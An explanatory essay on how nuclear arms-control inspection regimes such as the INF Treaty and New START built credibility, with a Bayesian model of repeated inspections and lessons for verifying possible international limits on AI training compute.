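# How inspection and verification regimes gain credibility through practice, and what carries over to AI agreements

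## What inspections can establish, and when repeating them adds confidence

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. In arms control, the evidence has come from satellites, seismometers, seals on uranium containers, and inspectors who count and measure missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a history and negotiators' guide from a Vienna research centre, traces nuclear verification to the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946. The resolution called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" but left open what inspectors could see and where they could go. Governments have been settling those questions treaty by treaty ever since.

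The question of what inspections can establish now arises again with AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from their talks includes this agreement.

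Neither step limits the development of AI. If governments or companies did agree on a limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs (the computations that produce or change an AI model), people would need a reason to believe the inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that the difficulty of checking compliance might cause such agreements to fail even where states could settle on the rules. Because there is no AI treaty to study, most of the evidence has to come from weapons treaties. The quality to look for in them is credibility, the justified belief that a regime would probably find a serious violation and would not invent one.

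### The instruments

Nearly every regime starts from a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds and where. Inspectors rarely search a country. They check a statement, and they have a fairly small set of instruments for doing so:

- A baseline inspection comes early. It checks the first declaration and sets the reference for later visits.
- Short-notice visits to declared sites show whether the numbers and types there match the latest exchange of data.
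- Portal monitoring is a continuous watch on everything that leaves a facility through its gates. American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, as the forum post *If you can't trust then verify* recalls, while Russian inspectors checked what came out of an American plant in Utah.
- A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice that one party demands because it suspects a violation.
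- National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. They need no invitation, and in most of the US-Soviet treaties the parties promised not to obstruct them.

Other arrangements protect the party under inspection. Managed access sets agreed limits on what inspectors may see, for example by letting the host cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Because inspections raise questions, most treaties also create a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties settle disputes over procedures and compliance.

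Mayhew and colleagues, several of whom have negotiated or run such regimes, judge that none of these instruments is reliable alone. The instruments work by overlap. For example, a missile that a satellite photographs at one base should also appear in the data exchange, and should not turn up a week later at another base under a different number. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to measure how intensive verification is, and point out that some instruments contribute more than others. A long list of inspection rights in a treaty may provide less verification than a single right of deep access.

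The aim of inspection is "sufficient confidence", which is less than certainty. Each government decides for itself how large a violation would have to be to matter, and what chance of missing one it can accept. In early 1963, when Washington and Moscow were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven (an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks discusses this episode). Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than seismological findings. The two sides did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

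How much doubt is acceptable also depends on what is at stake. If one side hid a tenth of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads, little would change. Once both sides are supposed to have none, one or two hidden warheads could decide a war, so a regime that was good enough at the start of disarmament may be too weak by the end.

### Safeguards and verification between rivals

Nuclear verification covers two different activities, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes writers on AI for conflating them. The first is safeguards, which the paper calls verification *inside* a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspection to check that nuclear material in a country's civilian industry stays in peaceful use, and tries to detect, in time, any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. The second is arms control, which is verification *between*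 states. Rivals agree on a restriction and a protocol for checking it, and each then judges whether what it observes of the other fits the terms. These protocols vary by treaty. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, put inspectors on each other's bases, while the monitoring network of the nuclear test-ban treaty works entirely from a distance.

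Safeguards and arms control inspectors check different things and risk exposing different secrets. Safeguards inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, which justifies broad access. Iraq's secret weapons programme, discovered in 1991, had run alongside an inspected civilian one. Arms control inspectors have mostly checked that the numbers, types and locations of declared items are as stated. An inspector who sees too much may learn a company's process design in a safeguards inspection, or the location of a target in an arms control inspection.

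An AI agreement could need safeguards inspections, arms control inspections, or both, and a good record in one is weak evidence about the other. A national regulator or an international agency that audits how companies use their chips would resemble safeguards, while American and Chinese officials checking each other's largest data centres would be arms control.

### Who has to believe the inspectors

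An inspection has to be credible to at least three audiences, including the inspecting party and the host. The inspecting party wants enough information to judge compliance, and assurance that nobody has tampered with its instruments or presented them with a decoy. The host wants assurance that the inspectors collect only what the agreement requires, and that their equipment is safe to run near its weapons or machines. It also has to believe that the process will clear an honest party. These are separate engineering problems, so a sealed detector that reveals no secrets may satisfy the host but leave the inspector unsure what the detector contains.

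Third parties are easier to forget. At a workshop that the Vienna centre held for 25 diplomats, military experts and officials, participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that inspections between two nuclear powers leave everyone else to take compliance on trust. This mattered to them because their states had given up such weapons partly in reliance on other states' promises.

A practice that builds confidence in one audience can do little to convince another, or even make that harder. Mayhew and colleagues advise parties to raise compliance worries early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions become fixed once accusations are public. This is probably good advice for the two parties, but ten years of quiet, successful dispute settlement will not persuade a country that never hears of it. If the inspecting side then announces a violation, outsiders will have little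 basis for judging the claim except their opinion of the accuser.

### What a clean record is worth

A party that has passed ten inspections looks safer than one that has passed only one. How much safer depends on a factor that the inspection record barely reflects, as an invented example shows.

Say that the inspecting side begins with a 10% suspicion that the other party is cheating. Each round of inspection would catch a cheat with probability 30%, the rounds are independent of one another, and an honest party never sets off a false alarm. Write *q* for the initial suspicion, *d* for the chance of detection in a round and *n* for the number of rounds that found nothing. A cheat gets through *n* rounds with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ, an honest party gets through with certainty, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

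$$P(\text{cheating}\mid n\ \text{clean rounds})=\frac{q(1-d)^n}{q(1-d)^n+(1-q)}$$

After five clean rounds, the estimated probability of a violation falls to 1.8%, and after ten, to 0.3%. Repeating the inspections makes up for each round having only a 30% chance of detection.

Some violations may go undetected however many times inspectors visit, for example because they take place at an undeclared site or on chips that the monitoring does not cover. If *b* is the probability that the method cannot detect the violation, a cheat gets through *n* rounds with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ, which replaces (1 − *d*)ⁿ in both places in the formula.

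| Chance that the method is blind to the violation | After 5 clean rounds | After 10 clean rounds | After any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8% | 0.3% | approaches 0% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 5.4% | never below 5.3% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 1.4% | never below 1.1% |

If there is an even chance that the method is blind, the second five rounds lower the suspicion by less than one percentage point, and the next thousand would hardly change it. Repeating an inspection adds confidence only to the extent that the method could have detected a violation. Worse, the clean record gives almost no sign that the method is blind. Ten rounds without a finding raise the chance of blindness only from 50% to about 53%, with the slight rise occurring because a blind method always finds nothing.

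More inspections cannot bring *b* down, but an exercise might. An exercise is a rehearsal of an inspection, sometimes with a violation planted for the inspectors to find, as in some rehearsals of warhead dismantlement. When a real inspection finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the host is honest or the inspectors are blind to the cheating. In an exercise, the organisers know that the violation is there. If the inspectors find it, the method can detect at least that sort of cheating. If they miss it repeatedly, the exercise has exposed a weakness with little harm done. Suppose a good exercise reduces the chance of blindness from 50% to 10%. Ten clean rounds then leave a suspicion of 1.4% instead of 5.4%, which is lower than any number of further visits could bring it without the exercise. The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that a real cheat would think of something the organisers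 did not.

The example overstates the effectiveness of inspection in a few ways. It assumes that a cheating host doesn't adapt, but each visit shows the host which rooms the inspectors ask for, how long their equipment takes to set up, what they photograph, and what they walk past. If the chance of detection starts at 30% and falls by a third after every visit, ten clean rounds bring the suspicion to 4.0%, not 0.3%, and it never gets below 3.9%. Inspectors learn too, and only evidence can show which side learns faster. Changing routines without notice helps the inspectors, but hosts have good reasons to prefer fixed procedures, which make cheating easier.

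Repeating inspections also raises the risk of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 2% a round, an honest party has an 18% chance of at least one unjust accusation over ten rounds. Repetition also takes time. Regular inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention generally take place no more than three times in ten years, and at that pace ten rounds take more than three decades. A regime for a fast-moving technology would need far more frequent inspections or another source of confidence.

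### Why better access can make an agreement impossible

States hardly ever agree to let inspectors go anywhere at any time, although such access would make detection close to certain and leave almost no blind spots. A single clean visit would then be stronger evidence of compliance than a decade of clean visits with weak access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the fullest account of why states refuse. It describes a transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could use.

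They build a bargaining model with two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can monitor it and respond, by building up its own forces or by attacking. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state catches it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state opens itself to inspection. As in the example above, the monitor can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm (Coe and Vaynman say in a note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results, while a high one would make deals harder to sustain). A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict. Call that saving *S*, call what a successful cheat would gain over being caught and punished *G*, and let δ be the weight that the states put on the next period. The potential cheat can be kept honest only if

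$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

The left side is the reward for good behaviour multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If cheating works faster or brings a larger gain, τ has to rise, so the inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. Where satellites and spies provide that level on their own, the states can make a deal without inspectors. In this model, a state tempted to cheat complies because of the chance of detection at the next visit, and the number of clean visits in the past does not affect its decision.

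There is also a ceiling on monitoring. Inspectors may learn where the host is weak, and if they learn enough, the monitoring state would do better to attack or out-arm the host than to keep the deal. The host foresees this and refuses access beyond a certain point. If this ceiling is above the floor, any level of monitoring between them will support an agreement. Otherwise no level will, however sincerely both sides want one. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat, because states could increase monitoring until it sufficed.

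Their best historical case is from the years between the world wars. Britain, France, the United States and others managed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories for commercial planes could switch to bombers and conscripts could return to the ranks, so only inspectors could have checked such limits, and Britain refused to accept inspectors. The Admiralty argued that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that Britain's safety depended on keeping this secret.

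Refusal of access is therefore poor evidence of guilt. Coe and Vaynman similarly attribute Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s to the danger inspections posed to him. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. They also claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspection without this danger, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. That is harder to accept with confidence, because it depends on the United States having wanted disarmament more than a new government in Baghdad.

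The arms races in the three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore large, but that share doesn't measure how much of the failure to control arms the trade-off explains, and the researchers chose the settings themselves. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), describes a different cause. It says that the uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

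The trade-off is worst where the forbidden item is small, quick to make and similar to something harmless, and where the same building holds other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the problem of technology with both civilian and military uses. A missile silo is easy to inspect, while a fermenter is hard because it can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Large clusters of AI chips fall somewhere in between. They are big, run hot, use a lot of power and are difficult to hide, as War on the Rocks observes, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military intelligence. A monitor checking whether a training run had stayed under a cap might ask for chip inventories and network traffic, which could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power.

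### What else practice can change

The floor and the ceiling can change. In the missile talks of the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then found that it was unwilling to accept them itself. By 1987, American negotiators had a narrower scheme, with a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than endanger the country. The weapons were much the same, but the procedure and each side's estimate of the risk had changed, and experience can change both.

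Inspectors get better with practice, which raises the chance of detection in each round. Their skill also fades, and Mayhew and colleagues worry about this now that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals has expired and the people who negotiated and ran such treaties are not passing on what they know. Repeated inspections also settle procedures. The inspection protocol of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ran to 74 pages, and its successor, New START, could use a simpler regime built on that experience. Settled procedures spare both sides new arguments at each site over what an inspector may touch, and they make an innocent irregularity less likely to look like a violation.

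A habit of resolving disputes is harder to write down and perhaps worth more. Two sides that have cleared up many small discrepancies in a commission have some reason to treat the next one as small. But having a commission does not guarantee this habit. The INF Treaty had one, and the treaty collapsed in 2019 partly because the parties did not make full use of the commission.

Repeated inspections also give hosts evidence about whether their secrets stay protected. A state that has received inspectors for years and seen no sign that a rival profited has grounds to allow a little more access, which raises the ceiling in Coe and Vaynman's model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because successful spying leaves no trace, just as successful cheating leaves inspectors nothing to find. The War on the Rocks article therefore calls for a design that lets the host itself check what the inspectors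 collected, kept and passed on, though it admits that whether anyone can build this for AI chips against a determined state is conjecture. It also warns that while a single report on a data centre may give away nothing, a long series can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments or how often its machines fail, and a rival who stores the reports can analyse them later with better tools.

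## Missile inspections between Washington and Moscow

The United States had asked for on-site inspections for more than thirty years before the Soviet Union first accepted them on its territory. Those first inspections covered army manoeuvres, not missiles. In September 1986, the two countries and 33 others agreed on the Stockholm Document. They promised 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, observers at exercises above 17,000 troops, and inspections from the ground or the air without a right of refusal. According to the State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, Moscow spent the first eighteen months of the talks arguing for declarations of good intent, and signalled only in the late summer of 1986 that it would accept inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported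 that no foreign power had previously had an automatic right to inspect forces deep inside the Soviet Union.

Governments used the new right sparingly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* reports five challenge inspections in 1987, one of them American, carried out by teams of four officers. Officers learn less from watching tanks cross a training ground than from walking through a missile base, so Moscow risked little by opening its training grounds first. Baker sees the same progression in the inspections that followed, which covered intermediate-range missiles first and the more important long-range ones later. It is hard to tell how much the earlier step caused the later one, because both followed from the same change of mind in the Soviet leadership.

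### Practising at home

The 1987 INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It entered into force on June 1, 1988, and inspections could begin thirty days later. The United States needed people to inspect 130 Soviet sites within two months, and others to escort Soviet inspectors around 31 American ones. The Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency for both jobs, and it started work in February 1988 with 40 military staff and two civilians in an empty office. Much of what follows comes from the agency's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, keeps online. Because one party's inspectors produced that history, it is better evidence about procedure than about what their hosts thought.

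That spring, the agency rehearsed the treaty's inspections at all 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, the staff who played the inspectors spoke Russian, worked from the treaty's site diagrams, and made requests only to the chief escort and the interpreters. They usually went through each site twice, and controllers criticised each visit. Two senior officers wanted to postpone the exercises because several team chiefs were unavailable, but the director, General Roland Lajoie, refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks.

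The rehearsals revealed problems that nobody would have found by reading the treaty. The agency owned almost nothing it needed and had to persuade other commands to lend aircraft, security staff and transport. It also had to make sure that air bases in different countries treated inspectors the same way. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, later said it was in America's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections began. The Soviet Union also held mock inspections and repaired living quarters at many missile sites for the visitors.

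The rehearsals could train hosts and inspectors in the same routine and so reduce the risk that clumsy escorting would look like concealment. The American account describes no violation planted for the inspectors to find, and the rehearsals did not show how well a team would do against someone trying to deceive it.

### Counting, watching and returning

A baseline inspection followed a timetable that both sides had practised:

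1. Sixteen hours before landing, the inspecting country sent the names of its team and aircrew, and the time at which the team chief would name a site.
2. The chief named the site after arrival. The host then had nine hours to get the team there.
3. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to count missiles, launchers and other equipment. They could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item that the treaty covered.
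4. The two team chiefs signed a report, and each government kept a copy.

The size rule in the third step protected unrelated secrets, since anything too small to hold a relevant piece of a missile stayed closed. It also made the declared dimensions important, and each country checked the other's figures. One special team from each country measured weapons at the sites where the other would destroy them. The American team chose one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment at random from each Soviet group. Later teams used those measurements as their standard.

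Between July 1 and late August 1988, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, an interpreter on one of the first American teams, had expected the inspections to be much more formal. She remembered hosts who went out of their way to show the team everything, as well as heat, dust and long waits in airports.

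The parties then had three years to destroy the missiles they had counted. Soviet crews blew missiles up at Kapustin Yar and Saryozek, while the Americans fired their missiles' motors in fixed stands. Inspectors from the other side watched. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives a total of 1,846 Soviet missiles, including 654 SS-20s, the three-warhead missiles that had caused the most alarm in Europe. The 846 American missiles included 234 Pershing IIs and 443 ground-launched cruise missiles. The two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles by May 1991.

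Watching a missile explode leaves an inspector little to judge, so it is the most convincing part of the regime. But it proves something only about declared missiles. In March 1990, East Germany disclosed that its army held SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. Moscow had supplied them and left them off its declaration. It said it had handed them over before the treaty. American teams had by then inspected Soviet sites in East Germany, but even perfectly accurate counts there could miss weapons held elsewhere by another army.

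When a base stopped its missile work, a closeout inspection checked that the work had in fact ended. Afterwards each side could return at short notice to a limited number of sites, up to 20 times a year in the first three years, 15 times in the next five and 10 times in the last five. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) breaks down the visits up to June 1994, apart from the permanent watch at two factories:

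| Type of inspection | What inspectors checked | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The first declaration | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | That banned activity at a site had ended | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | That banned items had not returned | 105 | 105 |

The official totals for the full thirteen years disagree. Ambassador Steven Steiner, the American representative on the treaty's commission, gave the totals as 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties in a speech printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's fact sheet, issued five days earlier, lists 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side. But 851 is the sum of Steiner's two numbers, so the fact sheet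 probably lists the combined total as the American one. The 1994 table also supports Steiner's figure. It adds up to 459 American inspections, and the treaty allowed 80 more short-notice visits by 2001, which would make 539.

By the same count, Russia and the other successor states used fewer than half of their last 80 visits. They may have lacked money or interest. By then the missiles were gone, and inspectors could learn little from another tour of an empty base.

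### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The ban on production was the hardest to check. A factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 and now assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long rather than 2.87. To be sure that no SS-20 was leaving the factory declared as another missile, inspectors had to detect that 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

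Up to 30 Americans lived at the factory gate but were never allowed inside. They kept watch around the clock, walked the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, and measured any vehicle that might hold a missile. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. This gave them a modest chance of finding any one disguised missile, but anyone trying to smuggle out a whole force of them would have had to avoid detection through many such inspections.

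The Soviet team went to a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, so Magna was inspected largely for reciprocity. The two teams used very different equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and four at Magna. The Americans measured wagons and trucks with an infrared scanner that fed a computer, while the Soviet inspectors used a long pole with black and white stripes.

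Reciprocity also governed daily life. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the American agencies handling Soviet requests at Magna repeatedly asked what the treaty required and how the Soviet side was treating Americans at Votkinsk. Each government had a reason to be reasonable because its own people were living under the other's rules. The Soviet team got a housing complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court, which its own government paid for. The Americans got a compound of about two and a half acres. Phyllis Sanders, the American team's nurse, wrote that residents had to ask a day ahead to leave it and that their hosts often refused.

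Problems at the gates went first to the two capitals and then to the treaty's consultative commission in Geneva. In December 1989 its members signed a memorandum of agreement that set out nearly every step of the work at the gates, down to radio use on patrol and the rotation of inspectors. By 2001 the commission had met 26 times and amended the memorandum 16 times. The treaty's main task was over by 1991, so this much adjustment suggests that the negotiators could not have written workable procedures in advance.

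### A missile waits in a shed

Within weeks of signing the memorandum, the two sides disagreed about one of its main provisions. The Americans had installed CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured a missile's second stage as its railway wagon passed through a building. They declared it ready in January 1990, but in February Soviet officials raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, the rules for operating the machine jointly, and radiation safety. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the system.

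According to the Federation of American Scientists, a wagon carrying a missile came through the gate on March 1. Peterson's team measured it by hand, and he asked for an X-ray. His hosts refused because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. Both sides agreed to park the wagon in a heated shed inside the American compound, where inspectors could watch it while the two governments talked. It stayed there for eight days. On the evening of March 9, plant officials announced that they would remove it immediately and that more wagons would leave without an X-ray.

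Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its rights. He had the wagon photographed and invoked a clause of the inspection protocol to demand to see inside the canister, which the Soviets then opened. Two more missiles left that day after being inspected by hand but not X-rayed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), this appeared to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty, and some in the administration worried that conservative critics would use the affair against the next arms agreements.

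The two governments sent experts to the factory, where they spent five days reviewing how CargoScan worked with the American commander and the officials responsible for the plant. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns but left the machine able to do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March it was scanning missiles. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* reports that the wagon in the shed had held a permitted intercontinental missile, and describes the affair as a rare low point in a cooperative record.

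The older, cruder procedures made the dispute easier to settle. While the X-ray was in dispute, inspectors could still measure a wagon, guard it and look into a canister, so Washington lost less evidence than the tone of its protest implied. The objections were also specific enough for engineers to address, and both governments wanted the treaty they were negotiating on long-range missiles. But the inspectors still had no control over the gate. When the host blocked an instrument it had already accepted in writing, they could only record the fact and complain.

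### Counting warheads from outside

The other technical problem arose at bases where the Soviet Union replaced SS-20s with SS-25s. The Americans feared that an SS-25 canister on a mobile launcher might conceal an SS-20. They found that they could check without opening every canister by detecting the fast neutrons that nuclear warheads give off, which pass through a canister's wall. An SS-25 carried one warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so the two missiles produced different neutron patterns.

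The method needed benchmark readings, which only the host could provide. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and measured both types of missile in their canisters, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the rules for later inspections. The team set up its detector outside each canister, and both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The team could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

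A tolerance of 50% was adequate because the difference to be detected was large. If the single warhead gave a count of 100, any count between 50 and 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give about 300. Ordinary variation in the readings would seldom cause a false alarm, and a fully armed SS-20 would still stand out. The detector responded to warheads, not missiles, so an SS-20 with a single warhead might have passed. The random opening dealt with that case, but it meant showing the Americans one missile per visit.

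The measurement suited both sides because it showed whether a missile was permitted or banned and revealed little else about the warheads. It worked because the two kinds of missile differed in something that a simple instrument could measure from outside, and because the host cooperated in setting the benchmark. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the detector to show that AI still lacks the kind of physical measurements arms control has had, which trained experts on both sides can check against an objective standard.

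### What passed to later treaties

Monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna and the short-notice inspections continued after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 and after the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet Union's active role, and inspectors gained new points of entry in Minsk, Kyiv and Almaty. Practice had produced a routine that officers could keep up while their governments were changing. This is strong evidence that the routine was durable, though all the new governments wanted good relations with Washington at the time.

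START I, which the presidents signed in July 1991 to reduce long-range weapons, took over both people and procedures from the INF Treaty. It introduced exhibitions, at which the host displays a bomber or missile so that the other side can record its dimensions. The first took place in Texas that September and resembled the measuring visits of 1988. General Robert Parker, who had succeeded Lajoie, and his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev, both served on exhibition teams. Steiner said in 2001 that the START inspection regime was based "in large part" on that of the INF Treaty. According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the On-Site Inspection Agency expanded to 760 people between 1991 and 1994 as treaties on conventional forces, chemical weapons and observation flights added to its work.

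After the INF inspections ended in 2001, an American team continued monitoring the plant gate at Votkinsk under START I almost without a break, evidently because the United States still thought it worthwhile. Russia did not use its own right under START I to monitor a plant continuously, according to the Arms Control Association.

Other governments could learn inspection procedures more easily than they could agree to use them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Parker and Medvedev explained their methods in May 1992 to officials from Israel and eleven other governments in the Middle East and North Africa. No regional inspection regime followed. The officials could learn in three days how to run a baseline inspection, but their governments had no bargain like the one on which Washington and Moscow had built their inspections.

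New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, kept what both sides had found most useful and dropped much of the rest. American inspectors had left Votkinsk when START I expired in 2009, and they did not return. The new treaty provided for two types of inspection, with a yearly quota of 18 for each side:

- Up to ten visits went to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The host told the team how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The team picked one, and the host opened its front end with the warheads under covers, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
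- Up to eight visits went to places such as storage and repair sites that held only weapons not ready for use, or to check that the host had destroyed or converted a weapon as declared.

At the first type of visit, inspectors could also use a neutron detector to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear really was. In 1989, inspectors had instead used the detector to tell a missile with three warheads from a missile with one. Each missile and bomber now had its own identifying number, and the parties notified each other when one moved or changed status. An inspector could compare the numbers at a base with the latest notices, which made a short visit more informative than it would have been under the INF Treaty.

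By the State Department's count, the parties carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START. Each side was entitled to 18 inspections a year, or 324 for both over nine years, so both used practically all of them. Moscow, by contrast, used fewer of its INF visits as the 1990s went on. The difference makes sense because under New START the weapons still existed, and the number of warheads on a missile could change between visits.

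The treaty required its Bilateral Consultative Commission to meet at least twice a year. The commission discussed issues such as how to share data from missile test flights and how to show that a converted weapon could no longer do its old job. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently removed the nuclear capability of some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers. The commission discussed this conversion dispute for years without settling it. Unlike the CargoScan dispute, this one affected how many weapons each side could keep, and no further treaty was close enough to give the two sides a reason to settle quickly.

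### Why inspectors could not settle the 9M729 dispute

The INF Treaty broke down over a missile that its inspectors never saw. Inspections ended at midnight on May 31, 2001, as the treaty provided, although its ban on missiles had no end date. After that, the parties had to rely on satellites and other national means, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks.

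In November 2018, Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, set out the American government's case about the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Each kind of test could look legal on its own, but in Washington's view the two together showed that the missile was banned.

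The Russian government replied that the missile could not fly that far and that the treaty did not cover it. In December 2018 it refused an American inspection, as Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reported. In January 2019 it gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres and displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow. American officials stayed away, saying that displaying a container proved nothing about range. Moscow's main complaint against the United States was that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, a comparison of the two countries' compliance, had already judged that the United States, if not yet in violation, was on the verge of it.

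Thirteen years of inspection experience could do little to settle the dispute over the 9M729, and the early end of the inspections was only part of the reason. The short-notice visits had covered declared sites, most of them closed, and the team at Votkinsk had watched a ballistic missile factory, so neither would have found a new cruise missile from another manufacturer. Even with access to the 9M729, inspectors would have had a harder task than their predecessors, because a missile's length and number of warheads can be measured from outside, while its range depends on fuel, engine and weight. The parties had agreed on benchmarks for the SS-20 and the SS-25 before any accusation was made. Agreeing on them for the 9M729 would have required Russia to reveal details of a new weapon and the United States to reveal how it followed Russian tests.

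The commission still existed, and any party could call a meeting. It met in 2016 and 2017 without result. By then it had no inspectors in the field to send it small problems, and the two sides brought it one large accusation and several counter-accusations. This seems the opposite of March 1990, when engineers who knew one another could alter a machine.

Baker writes that the strongest verification systems, including the INF Treaty's, have had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile. If Baker means the 9M729, American intelligence detected it, not the inspections, which had ended long before. The case also shows that detection may achieve little. Washington was convinced that Russia had violated the treaty, and its NATO allies publicly agreed in December 2018. Moscow denied it, and governments outside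 the alliance had no neutral finding to consult. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

### How New START ended

New START's inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and after the INF Treaty ended. They stopped in March 2020, when both sides suspended travel as a precaution against the pandemic. The two presidents extended the treaty for five years in early 2021, but the inspections never resumed.

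In August 2022, Washington wanted to restart inspections, but Russia withdrew its sites from them. Ritter (2022), an opinion article by a member of the first American team at Votkinsk, gives the Russian explanation that the United States was seeking a one-sided advantage, since American inspectors could reach Russia but Russian inspectors could not reach American sites. Moscow blamed Western sanctions, particularly restrictions on visas and flights. Washington denied that these were an obstacle. The consultative commission could have discussed the dispute at a meeting planned for November 2022, but Russia called the meeting off shortly beforehand.

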